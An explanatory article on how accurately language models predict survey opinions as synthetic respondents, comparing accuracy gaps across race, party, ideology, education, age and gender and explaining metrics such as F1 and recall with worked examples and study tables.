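# Why language models predict some groups' opinions less accurately: race, age, education and party

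## How language models are used to predict people's opinions

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to follow a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of which expresses opinions, so a model can produce a plausible answer to a survey question. It can also produce a plausible answer for a particular kind of person, such as a retired farmer or a student who votes Democratic. A simulated person whose answers stand in for a real person's is called a synthetic respondent, and a set of them is called a synthetic sample or silicon sample.

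Language models are attractive mainly because they are fast and cheap. Researchers can also ask a model the same questions repeatedly without respondent fatigue. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a surge of interest among academics, polling companies, consulting firms, Fortune 500 companies and start-ups, including some start-ups that investors already value at around a billion dollars.

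*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the professional association of American pollsters, describes three uses of synthetic respondents. Survey designers test questionnaires on them before any human sees the questions, to catch confusing wording or broken question order. Some researchers use them to fill in missing answers or to estimate the views of groups with few real respondents. Some vendors sell samples with no human respondents at all, which the task force considers particularly risky. The task force also suspects that synthetic answers are least accurate for the populations that cost the most to survey, which are also the ones where synthetic answers would save the most money.

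Political campaigns are interested too. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher whose team wrote guidelines for parties that want to use simulated focus groups. Novelli accepts simulated groups for internal brainstorming but not for decisions such as whether to enter an alliance. Pew Research Center, a large non-partisan polling organisation, experiments with synthetic respondents but does not use them to report public opinion, as its methods chief Courtney Kennedy explains in the center's *Q&A* on threats to polling. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, lists synthetic AI surveys among the reasons for the difficulty.

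### Persona prompting

The commonest method is persona prompting: the researcher tells the model a person's attributes and has it answer as that person. An invented prompt might run:

> I am 46 years old. I am a Black woman and I live in Ohio. I finished high school. I usually vote for Democrats and I go to church most weeks. Should the government spend more on public transport, less, or about the same as now? My answer is:

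The model then continues the text. The researcher can take the word it produces as the answer, or examine the probabilities it assigns to "more", "less" and "the same".

The method comes from *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues. They used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, to predict the votes of participants in the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. For each participant, they used survey answers to write a short first-person backstory. It gave the person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, party, political ideology, interest in politics, church attendance and whether they discussed politics with family and friends. For 2012 and 2016, it also included the person's state and feelings about the American flag. The researchers then had GPT-3 complete a sentence beginning "In 2016, I voted for" (or the year in question) and recorded the probability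 it assigned to each candidate's name. When they needed a single predicted vote, they counted it as Republican if the Republican candidate's probability was above one half.

Taking the backstories from a real survey solved a problem that would otherwise have sunk the exercise. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate, so a model's unprompted opinions tell little about the public. Argyle and colleagues split the prediction into two parts:

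P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The sum runs over all the backstories. The model supplies the first factor, how a person of each kind votes, and the survey supplies the second, how common each kind of person is. Using the survey's proportions corrects for having too many young men in the training text, for example, but not for a model that wrongly predicts how older women vote. The procedure therefore depends on the first factor being right for each group separately. Argyle and colleagues named this property algorithmic fidelity, and they judged that GPT-3 had a good deal of it in American politics.

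### Three other methods

Instead of simulating individuals, a researcher who wants a group's opinions can ask the model for percentages, such as the share of Republicans who would choose each answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this with other ways of getting a group's answers from the same model. They scored each prediction by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is a complete miss. GPT-4 scored 0.229 on average when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out thirty sample answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read its raw probabilities for each answer option. Assuming that every option is equally popular would have scored 0.363, so whether GPT-4 did better or worse than that assumption depended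 on how the researchers extracted its predictions.

A different approach is to train on survey data, as Kim and Lee (2023) did in *AI-Augmented Surveys* with half a century of answers from the General Social Survey. A language model, Alpaca-7B, converts the wording of each question into numbers. Each respondent and each survey year also gets a set of numbers, which start out random and are adjusted during training until the predictions fit the known answers. Another network combines the three sets into a probability that the respondent would agree with the question in that year. Adding up the individual predictions, weighted to make the sample resemble the country, gives an estimate for the whole public. The system did well at filling in answers for years when the survey left a question out, but only modestly well on questions the survey had never included.

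The last method is the digital twin, a synthetic respondent that draws on many of one real person's earlier answers as well as demographics. Some versions use long interviews. According to Rothschild and colleagues, Park and colleagues found in 2024 that interview transcripts gave more accurate survey answers than a short list of attributes did. But digital twins can still estimate public opinion poorly despite the extra information, as they did in a Pew Research Center test that Smith (2026) reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

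Personas and twins are not clearly distinct. Argyle and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. That is more information than a demographic description contains, but much less than most people would expect a twin to be based on.

### Individual answers and group shares

All these methods try to predict either each person's opinion or the share of a group that holds an opinion, and success at one does not imply success at the other. Suppose that Ana and Ben support a new tax while Carla and Dev oppose it. If a model predicts that Ana and Ben oppose the tax and Carla and Dev support it, its prediction of 50% support matches what a survey of the four would find, but it is wrong about every person.

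A model can also predict most individuals correctly but get the overall level of support wrong. Suppose Carla changes her mind and supports the tax, so only Dev opposes it, and the model predicts that all four people support it. The model is right about three of the four, but it puts support at 100% when the true figure is 75%.

Two measures distinguish accuracy about individuals from accuracy about groups. Individual accuracy is the share of people whose answer the model predicts correctly. Subgroup error is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the predicted and surveyed answer shares within one group. In the first example, both are zero because the model gets every person's answer wrong but predicts the shares exactly.

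A milder version of this appears in GPT-3's actual results. The table compares GPT-3's average predicted probability of a Republican vote with the Republican share of the two-party vote that survey participants reported. It also shows how often GPT-3's prediction for a person matched that person's reported vote.

| Election | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Republican vote, survey | Difference in points | Individual votes matched |
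|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 1.3 | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 4.5 | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 6.0 | 89% |

With each successive election, GPT-3 predicted more individual votes correctly but missed the overall result by more. In 2012 it was wrong about roughly one voter in seven, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so its overall result was close. In their eleven-question test, Argyle and colleagues expected GPT-3 to reproduce the pattern of answers across many people, not each person's answer.

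*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that models that predicted individuals well still did not always predict whole distributions well. General-purpose models tended to understate how much people differ, but they predicted the average more accurately than models specially trained on behavioural data. The specially trained models preserved more of the variety but often predicted individuals less accurately. The tests used economic games and personality questionnaires, so applying the results to political opinions is a guess, though a reasonable one.

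Some uses require predicting the share of people who give each answer, such as when a newspaper wants to know how many people back a policy. Others, such as filling in the blanks in a real person's questionnaire, require predicting that person's own answers.

### The surveys on the other side of the comparison

To score a prediction, researchers need a benchmark survey, meaning a survey of real people that they treat as the right answer. Four American ones come up repeatedly:

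- The General Social Survey has tracked Americans' social attitudes since 1972, with many questions repeated over the decades.
- The American National Election Studies interview citizens around presidential elections about their votes, parties and political views.
- The American Trends Panel is Pew Research Center's standing panel of randomly selected adults, whom it recruits by post from a list of home addresses.
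- The Cooperative Election Study is an online survey of tens of thousands of adults in election years, big enough to look at fairly small groups.

The survey results used to check predictions are also estimates. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* uses a panel wave with 5,119 respondents and a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points for the full sample. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so the margin is about 5 points for a group that makes up a tenth of the respondents. Even a perfect prediction would therefore appear less accurate for a small group than for a large one.

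The models being tested keep changing. Some of the most frequently cited results in this field come from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are both several generations old by the end of 2026. Companies also update their models without announcing it, and Rothschild and colleagues warn researchers not to assume that past performance, good or bad, will carry over. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the model and the year of the test.

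### Accuracy gaps

An accuracy gap is the difference between two groups in individual accuracy or in subgroup error. If a model correctly predicts the answers of 70% of white respondents and 62% of Black respondents, the gap in individual accuracy is 8 percentage points. If its predicted shares are off by an average of 5 points for Democrats and 9 for Republicans, the gap in subgroup error is 4 points. The model may predict a group less accurately on one measure but not on the other. Some studies instead report F1 scores, which depend on how well a model identifies the people who gave each answer.

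These gaps appear even when the model is given detailed information about each person. In the Pew test, Smith found that the digital twins were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Such gaps are harder to interpret, because at least three different things could produce them.

A model may predict a group's opinions poorly because of a flaw in the model itself. Its training text may have contained little writing by members of the group, or a lot of writing about them by other people, so that it learned a caricature of them. This kind of error is model bias, and it would remain even if the group's members were perfectly predictable.

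Some groups may also be harder to predict. If members of a group often disagree with each other, and the prompt doesn't indicate who holds which view, even the best possible predictor will make many mistakes about them. Argyle and colleagues gave this explanation for GPT-3's poor results with voters who lean towards neither party.

The test can also create or widen a gap. The benchmark may include too few members of a group to measure its views well, or the wording of the prompt may suit some groups better than others. Scoring can matter too, because always guessing the most popular answer gives high individual accuracy wherever one answer dominates. All three causes can operate at once, and the size of a gap alone does not show how much each contributes.

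## Which groups are predicted worse, and by how much

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), the newest large comparison, used persona prompting with three leading models and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Across all the questions, the models predicted the opinions of disadvantaged groups (people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities) less accurately than those of other people.

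The models also did worse than simply assuming that every group gives the survey's average answer. Suppose 60% of all respondents support a policy, with support at 65% among graduates and 50% among people who left school early. Predicting 60% for both groups would be off by 5 percentage points for graduates and 10 for early leavers. A model that predicts 75% for graduates and 38% for early leavers correctly identifies which group is more supportive, but it is off by 10 and 12 points.

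This comparison slightly favors the crude method, which uses the real survey's average. Someone who replaced the survey with a model would not have that average. A model could do worse than the crude method because it gets the differences between groups wrong, or only because it gets the overall level of support wrong.

A model can predict too large a difference between two groups (exaggeration) or too small a one (between-group flattening). Researchers disagree about which error is more common. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that the digital twins in Pew Research Center's test tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models make groups look more alike than they are. Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic, and found that the models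 rarely predicted correctly which groups differ most.

It is also unclear on which kinds of question models understate the differences between groups and on which they exaggerate them. In *Necessary for What?*, the models kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes. Ratto found that on some questions models erased differences in access to services and other everyday experiences, while exaggerating differences by education, sex, and race or ethnicity. These findings could both be right, since a person's circumstances are not quite the same as their experience of using a service. But a researcher trying to correct a model's predictions for a new question would not know whether to move the predictions for each group further apart or closer together.

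### Race and ethnicity

Smith reported in September 2026 that Pew's digital twins were especially prone to error for some groups, including Black adults. Some of the most detailed figures on race come from Verasight, a company that surveys an online panel.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) asked several OpenAI models to predict whether each of 1,500 American adults in a June 2025 Verasight poll approved of the way Donald Trump was handling the presidency. Each model received a short persona giving the person's age, gender, race or ethnicity, education, income, state, ideology and party. The most accurate model, GPT-4o-mini, overestimated disapproval among Black respondents by 15 points (85% predicted, 70% actual) and underestimated it among respondents in the "other race" category by 20 points (40% predicted, 60% actual). Its error for Hispanic respondents was 4 points.

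Part of these errors has nothing to do with race, because GPT-4o-mini overestimated disapproval in the sample as a whole, at 60% instead of 55%. But it also exaggerated the difference between Black respondents and the whole sample. They were 15 points more likely to disapprove in the survey and 25 points more likely in the predictions. For respondents in the "other race" category, the model got the direction of the difference wrong. They were 5 points more likely to disapprove than the whole sample in the survey, but 20 points less likely in the predictions.

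These figures also allow a small version of Ratto's comparison with the crude method. In the whole survey, 55% disapproved of Trump's performance and 42% approved. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's error for each group that Morris singled out with the error from assuming that the group matched the whole survey.

| Group and answer | GPT-4o-mini's error, in points | Error from assuming the survey average, in points |
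|---|---|---|
| Black, disapprove | 15 | 15 |
| Hispanic, disapprove | 4 | 7 or 11 |
| Other race, disapprove | 20 | 5 |
| Young people, disapprove | 8 | 13 |
| Aged 30 to 44, approve | 10 | 5 |

The Hispanic row has two possible values because Morris gives the figures as 62% and 66% without saying which is the survey's. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than the crude method for two groups, less accurate for two and equally accurate for Black respondents. Its average error across the five groups was about 11 points, against 9 or 10 for the crude method. Morris picked these groups as illustrations, so they may not be typical. The average error across all the race and age groups in the analysis was 8 points.

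The survey figures are uncertain for groups this small. If about 180 of the 1,500 respondents were Black, the margin of sampling error on the 70% figure would be about 7 points. That is too small to explain a 15-point miss, but sampling error might explain the 4-point miss for Hispanic respondents.

Verasight's later reports give larger errors for the same test. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) puts the subgroup error on Trump approval at more than 10 points. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports that predictions of Hispanic and Black respondents' opinions were off by roughly 15 points on average. That average is hard to reconcile with a 4-point error on Hispanic disapproval, unless it includes other questions or answer options. The 8-point figure is the safest of the three because it appears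 in the original report next to results for particular groups.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to want synthetic respondents to do badly, but it publishes its prompts and reports good results as well as bad ones. In the 2025 follow-up, Morris and colleagues got within one point of the real figures for how people planned to vote in the 2026 congressional elections. They used GPT-5 and an older model, and gave them each person's voting record and, in one version, their opinion of Trump's tariffs. The version with the most information still missed opinion on deporting undocumented immigrants by 11.3 points, and errors were larger for subgroups than for the whole sample.

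In its most recent test, in June 2026, Verasight built 1,000 synthetic respondents from census records of adult citizens. It used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each one's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. From these profiles, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 estimated how likely each person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. Its predictions for the whole country were off by 6.6 points on average. Morris and colleagues found that errors for racial groups were mostly in the high single digits, only slightly larger than the national error.

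In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) also examined the direction of the errors. They gave six models the profiles of 978 people from a nationally representative survey and compared the models' answers with the people's own on 20 questions. For each attribute, they then used regression, which separates the effect of one attribute from the effects of others, to estimate the difference in error between two groups that are otherwise alike. A positive number means that the models overstated a group's concern about the climate, relative to the comparison group. They treat a difference of 0.01 as one point on the answer scale.

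Relative to white respondents, the models overestimated Black respondents' concern about climate change by 3 points. But Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, by Lee and colleagues, in which models underestimated Black Americans' climate beliefs. The rule "models make Black people sound more progressive than they are" would therefore fit the Trump approval results and one of the climate studies, but not the other.

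Models sometimes make larger errors for white people. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares models with the Cooperative Election Study on how much members of a group agree. The models overestimated disagreement within both racial groups in the comparison, and the error was larger for white respondents. A model could therefore predict the average white opinion well and still misjudge how much white people's opinions vary.

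Cultural attributes other than race also cause problems. In *Necessary for What?*, models flattened attitudes most for ethnic origin and religious affiliation. Many studies of accuracy gaps do not break their results down by religion, so they would miss the effect for religious groups.

### Party and ideology

Models predicted Republicans' opinions less accurately than Democrats' in Pew's test, according to Smith, but Verasight's 2026 test found the reverse. The average error in Verasight's test was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The 2.1-point difference between the two parties comes from only 16 questions, and a different set of questions might have reversed it.

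The errors for all three groups were much bigger than the 6.6 points for the whole country. This is surprising because ordinary polls are least reliable for small groups, and Democrats and Republicans are both large groups. Morris and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's predictions for each party were too close to an even split, with Democrats not left-leaning enough and Republicans not right-leaning enough. These errors partly cancelled out in the national figures. Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the national error from 6.8 points to 6.7.

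The two tests used different kinds of synthetic respondent, which might explain some of the disagreement. Pew's digital twins represented real people, but Verasight had to estimate each synthetic respondent's party. It estimated party and 2024 vote with separate regressions, so it may have created too many Democrats who voted for Trump and too many Republicans who voted against him. That would make the parties look more alike before GPT-5.4 answered any questions. Morris and colleagues attribute more than half of the national error, about 3.6 of the 6.6 points, to estimating people's attitudes in this way.

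Independents had the smallest error of the three groups in Verasight's test, but Kim and Lee found that their model was less accurate for people without a party. These results are compatible because Verasight measured error for each group as a whole, while Kim and Lee measured accuracy for individuals. A model can correctly predict that independents split evenly on a question without correctly predicting how each of them answers.

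Results for ideology are just as mixed. In the climate study, Kim and colleagues found that people who called themselves very conservative had the largest error of any single attribute. The models underestimated their concern about the climate by 7.7 points relative to moderates. The models also underestimated liberals' concern by 2.9 points, but the differences for conservatives and very liberal people were too small to distinguish from chance.

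Kim and colleagues call the overall pattern compression, because the models tended to overestimate concern in less concerned groups and underestimate it in more concerned ones. The models' answers also had 28% less variance (a measure of spread) than the real ones, on average. The result for very conservative people does not fit this pattern well, since compression should make them look more concerned, not less.

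The models appear to have a different problem in the Cooperative Election Study comparison, where they predicted too much variety of opinion within ideological groups. The excess was largest for liberals and smallest for very conservative people, the group whose views on climate change the models predicted least accurately.

### Education, income and work

The results for education and income conflict less than those for party, although the gaps may be small. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Kim and Lee's model was also less accurate for people of low socioeconomic status. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) found the same pattern for education, but the gap was much weaker in the United States than in Chile.

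In Verasight's 2026 test, GPT-5.4's average error ranged from 7.6 points for the education group it predicted best to 9.6 points for the one it predicted worst. This 2-point gap is small compared with the errors themselves, so the model's estimates for graduates would not be much more reliable than its estimates for people who never went to college.

A small average gap could hide large errors on particular questions. Ratto found that on some questions models erased group differences in access to services. Suppose 30% of low-income people and 10% of high-income people have trouble getting a doctor's appointment, and a model predicts 15% for both. It is 5 points off for the richer group but 15 points off for the poorer one. A health department that relied on the prediction would think the problem was half as common among poor people as it is, and would see no reason to direct more help to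 them. If the same model did well on questions about television and holidays, its average error by income might still look small.

On climate change, Kim and colleagues found that the models slightly overestimated the concern of people with higher incomes, but found no significant effect of education. That does not quite contradict Ratto, because the regression measures whether errors lean in one direction. If a model's estimates of concern were 20 points too high for half of the people who left school early and 20 points too low for the other half, the errors would average out to zero and the regression would not show them.

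Employment is the attribute with the least evidence. Ratto compared people by employment, but neither Verasight nor Kim and colleagues give separate results for people without jobs. Unemployed people, students, carers and retired people may all count as not working, and we have no particular reason to expect a model to be equally wrong about all of them.

### Age

There is no clear pattern by age. In the June 2025 poll, Morris found that GPT-4o-mini predicted 76% disapproval of Trump among young people, when the survey showed 68%. The model also overestimated disapproval in the whole sample by 5 points, so most of this 8-point error was not specific to the young. It got the age difference roughly right, predicting that disapproval among young people would be 16 points higher than in the whole sample, when the survey showed a gap of 13 points. It did worse for people aged 30 to 44, whose approval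 it missed by 10 points.

In Verasight's 2026 test, errors by age were mostly in the high single digits, much like those by race. In the climate results, the models underestimated concern very slightly more with each additional year of age, which adds up to about 2 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old who are otherwise alike.

*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* found that predictions were less accurate for older people, more so in Chile than in the United States. Ratto also compared age groups, but the groups Ratto lists as less accurately predicted are defined by education, income, work and race or ethnicity. Any general disadvantage for the old or the young is probably smaller than the disadvantages for those groups, or depends more on the topic.

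### Gender

The clearest result on gender comes from the climate study, where all six models underestimated women's concern relative to men's, by an average of 2.1 points. Kim and colleagues found no other attribute on which all six models erred in the same direction.

The result depends heavily on the rest of the prompt, though. The models slightly understated the difference between women's and men's concern when Kim and colleagues told them people's gender and race, but overestimated women's concern relative to men's by 13.5 points when the prompt left out race.

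There is little other evidence on gender. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* reports lower accuracy for women. Ratto found that models exaggerated differences between the sexes on some questions, but did not report lower overall accuracy for either sex. Verasight published errors by race, age, education and party, but not by gender.

The climate result shows that models underestimate women's concern relative to men's, but this doesn't establish that they predict women less accurately. The models could be wrong about women, about men, or about both in opposite directions. If a model overestimates men's concern by 2 points and gets women's exactly right, the regression shows a 2-point underestimate for women relative to men, even though the model predicted men less accurately.

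### Combinations of attributes

Checking one attribute at a time can miss errors that affect only people with a particular combination of attributes. In the climate study's survey, white women were more concerned about the climate than white men, and Hispanic women more than Hispanic men, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models predicted that women would be more concerned in all three groups, so they got the direction of the gender gap wrong only for Black people.

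The table shows how the models' errors for women compared with their errors for men of the same race or ethnicity.

| Group | Error for women relative to men, in points | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| White | −3.0 | Yes |
| Hispanic | −3.7 | Only weakly |
| Black | +4.2 | Yes |
| All respondents | −2.1 | Yes |

An audit of gender alone would find the figure in the last row. Correcting the predictions by slightly raising every woman's predicted concern would improve the predicted gap between white women and white men but worsen the one between Black women and Black men.

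Adding ideology produces even larger differences. Among very conservative Black respondents, the models underestimated men's concern by 19 points and overestimated women's by 5. Among very conservative Hispanic respondents, they overestimated men's concern by 10 points and underestimated women's by 14.

These numbers probably rest on very few people. The regression for Black respondents covers 11,951 pairs of model and human answers. Each person could contribute up to 120 pairs, from 20 questions and six models, so there were only about 100 Black respondents. Probably few of them were very conservative, and even fewer were very conservative women. Using six models produces more pairs to analyse but does not make such a small group more representative.

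Some patterns could also appear by chance. Kim and colleagues ran separate regressions for four racial groups, each comparing women with men at four ideological positions relative to moderates. With sixteen comparisons, about one would look significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The Hispanic result passes a stricter 1% threshold, so it is less likely to be a fluke, but its size could easily change in a bigger survey. The simpler combination of race and gender is better supported because it uses everyone in each racial group.

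Bigger surveys would help settle this, but they are expensive, and some combinations of traits are rare in any sample. Synthetic respondents would be most useful for these rare combinations if they worked, but models also tend to do badly with other uncommon groups, such as Black Republicans.

### Differences between models

Some gaps change with the model. Ratto found that models distorted groups differently, sometimes misrepresenting the same group in different ways on the same question. In the climate study, Meta's Llama 3 overestimated conservatives' concern by 7.5 points relative to moderates, while OpenAI's GPT-5 underestimated it by 2.7. GPT-5 and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, were much more alike.

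Newer models are not always more accurate. In the June 2025 poll, the average error for the whole sample ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on which OpenAI model made the predictions. Morris found that o3 and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o-mini.

Most of the precise figures for subgroups also come from questions about politics, where models seem to do relatively well. Verasight separately tested GPT-5.2 with 2,000 respondents and 52 questions, most of them not about politics. The average error for the whole sample was 14.5 points. The errors in the table below might therefore be larger for questions about health, technology or everyday life.

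| Attribute | Direction | Size | Consistency across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | Usually less accurate for minorities | 15 points for Black and 4 for Hispanic respondents on Trump disapproval (Morris); mostly high single digits in 2026 (Morris and colleagues) | Fairly consistent on accuracy; conflicting on whether models overestimate or underestimate Black Americans' climate concern |
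| Party | Republicans worse in Pew's test, Democrats worse in Verasight's | 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans, 10.4 for independents (Morris and colleagues) | Conflicting |
| Ideology | Very conservative people's climate concern underestimated | 7.7 points relative to moderates (Kim and colleagues) | Varies by model and by measure |
| Education | Less accurate for people with less education | Errors of 7.6 to 9.6 points across education groups (Morris and colleagues) | Fairly consistent, but the gap looks small in the United States |
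| Income and work | Less accurate for people with lower incomes or no work (Ratto) | No reliable figure | Fairly consistent for income; little evidence on work |
| Age | No clear direction | 8 points for young people and 10 for those aged 30 to 44 on Trump approval questions (Morris) | Conflicting |
| Gender | Women's climate concern underestimated relative to men's | 2.1 points (Kim and colleagues) | Same direction in all six models, but reversed when the prompt left out race |
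| Race with gender | Black women's climate concern overestimated relative to Black men's, the reverse of the error for white women | 4.2 points (Kim and colleagues) | One study, with about 100 Black respondents |

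## How summary scores hide errors on minority answers and minority groups

Studies of synthetic respondents usually condense thousands of predictions into one score. Two reasonable scores for the same predictions can differ on which group the model predicts less accurately. Errors on minority answers, the options that few respondents choose, are especially easy to miss.

### Precision, recall and F1

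Suppose that 850 of 1,000 people answer A to a question and the other 150 answer B. A model that predicts each person's answer finds 820 of the A answers and 70 of the B answers. A confusion matrix sets the predictions against the real answers:

| | Model predicts A | Model predicts B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person answered A | 820 | 30 | 850 |
| Person answered B | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

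The model correctly predicts the answers of 890 out of 1,000 people, so its individual accuracy is 89%. But always guessing A would score 85%, and the model is wrong about more than half of the people who answered B.

Precision and recall measure success on one answer at a time:

precision = correct predictions of the answer ÷ all predictions of the answer

recall = correct predictions of the answer ÷ all people who gave the answer

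For B, precision is 70 ÷ 100 = 0.70 and recall is 70 ÷ 150 = 0.47. The model is usually right when it predicts B, but it doesn't predict B often enough. Per-class F1 combines the two numbers in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 0.56 for B and 0.94 for A. A model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. If it predicted B for everyone, its recall for B would be perfect, but its precision would be 0.15 and its F1 only 0.26.

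There are two common ways to combine the F1 scores for all the answers:

macro F1 = sum of the F1 scores ÷ number of answer options

weighted F1 = sum of (share of people who gave the answer × F1 for that answer)

In the example, macro F1 is 0.75 and weighted F1 is 0.88. Weighted F1 is close to accuracy here because B gets only 15% of the weight.

Researchers concerned about rare answers often use macro F1. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tests how well models sort Germans' written reasons for taking part in a survey. It uses macro F1 because a model that favours the most common category can otherwise get a misleadingly good score. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) also uses macro F1 to score predictions of individual answers to American and German surveys.

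Researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different calculations, as Opitz explains in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024). Some average the F1 scores of the individual answers. Others average precision and recall across the answers and then compute F1 from those two averages, which can change the result by as much as 0.5. Opitz also notes that weighted F1 can move in the wrong direction, for instance by falling when a model gets one more person right.

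### The same predictions, split by group

Now suppose the 1,000 people belong to two groups. Most of the larger group answers A, and most of the smaller group answers B. The predictions are the same as before.

| | Larger group (800 people) | Smaller group (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A answers found | 766 of 770 | 54 of 80 |
| B answers found | 2 of 30 | 68 of 120 |
| Individual accuracy | 96% | 61% |
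| Accuracy of always guessing the group's commonest answer | 96.25% | 60% |
| F1 for B | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Macro F1 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Share answering B, actual | 3.75% | 60% |
| Share answering B, predicted | 0.75% | 47% |

Accuracy is 35 points higher for the larger group, but F1 for B and macro F1 are both higher for the smaller one. Accuracy is high in the larger group because nearly everyone there gives the same answer. The model is very poor at finding the exceptions, but this barely lowers its accuracy because there are so few of them.

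The model also does no better than guessing each group's most common answer. That rule would get 770 people right in the larger group and 120 in the smaller one, for a total of 890, the same as the model. A predictor that used only people's group membership would therefore show much the same accuracy gap.

Accuracy even rewards a model for ignoring disagreement. Li, Li and Qiu prove this in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025). Suppose that a share p of a group holds one of two opinions and the model gives that opinion with probability q, with no other information about the person. The chance of a match is:

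q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

When more than half of a group holds one of two opinions, a model matches more individuals the more often it gives that opinion, so it scores best by giving it every time. In the smaller group, a model that answered B at random 60% of the time would reproduce the overall split of opinion almost perfectly but match only 52% of individuals. Answering B every time would match 60% of them, but the model's answers would show none of the group's disagreement.

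F1 has a different problem, because it depends on how common an answer is. Suppose the model found 67.5% of the A answers and 56.7% of the B answers in the larger group, as it does in the smaller one. It would find 17 of the 30 B answers instead of 2, but it would also wrongly predict B for about 250 people who answered A. F1 for B would still be 0.11. Comparing F1 between groups can therefore mislead when their opinions differ, and researchers usually compare groups because of those differences.

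Recall is the proportion of people who gave an answer that the model predicts correctly, so a change in how common the answer is does not by itself change recall. Opitz suggests macro recall, the average recall across all answers, for researchers who want to treat every answer equally. Macro recall is 0.53 for the larger group and 0.62 for the smaller one, and always guessing the same answer would score 0.50 in both.

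The pooled F1 for B is 0.56, which doesn't show how poorly the model predicts B in the larger group, where F1 is 0.11. The pooled score is much closer to the smaller group's 0.64 because most of the people who answer B are in that group.

A model can also get better at predicting a minority answer without getting better at predicting a minority group's answers. B is a minority answer in the whole sample but the majority answer in the smaller group. If the model correctly predicted the 28 B answers it misses in the larger group, its pooled F1 for B would rise from 0.56 to 0.71, but its predictions for the smaller group would not improve.

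The last two rows of the table show how accurately the model predicts each group's opinion. The model underestimates support for B by 3 points in the larger group and by 13 in the smaller one, where it gets the majority opinion wrong.

### Votes for small German parties

In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (2024), von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, predict how 1,905 Germans had voted in the 2017 federal election. The prompts were in German and described each person's demographics, ideology, party identification and views on immigration and inequality. On average, 46% of the predictions matched the person's reported vote.

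The researchers also fitted a regression to predict the reported votes from the same personal details, and scored its predictions the same way. The table lists the outcomes from most to least common.

| Reported vote | People | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 504 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 338 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Greens | 224 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Did not vote | 205 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
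| FDP (economic liberals) | 200 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| The Left | 188 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| AfD (far right) | 162 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Small parties | 73 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Invalid vote | 11 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Weighting GPT-3.5's F1 scores by the number of people in each row gives 0.46, the same as its overall score in the study. Weighting the nine rows equally gives a macro F1 of only 0.35, because the model did badly on small parties, non-voters and invalid votes.

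How common an answer is only partly explains how well a model predicts it. GPT-3.5 predicted FDP voters less well than Left voters, even though the FDP had slightly more voters. According to von der Heyde and colleagues, the model relied heavily on party identification, and only about half of the people who voted for the FDP, the AfD or a small party identified with the party they chose.

The regression's scores help distinguish votes that are hard to predict from votes that GPT-3.5 predicts badly. The scores are slightly inflated because the regression was tested on the same people it learned from, but they roughly indicate the predictability ceiling, the best score that any predictor could reach with the same information. Non-voters were hard for both methods to predict. The regression predicted AfD voters much better than GPT-3.5 did, and the difference of 0.25 is the largest in the table.

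An even simpler rule, predicting that everyone voted for the party they identified with, would have been right more often than GPT-3.5. The study's breakdown of votes by party identification implies that this rule would have been right for about 55% of the sample, counting everyone without a party as a miss. GPT-3.5's prompts included party identification.

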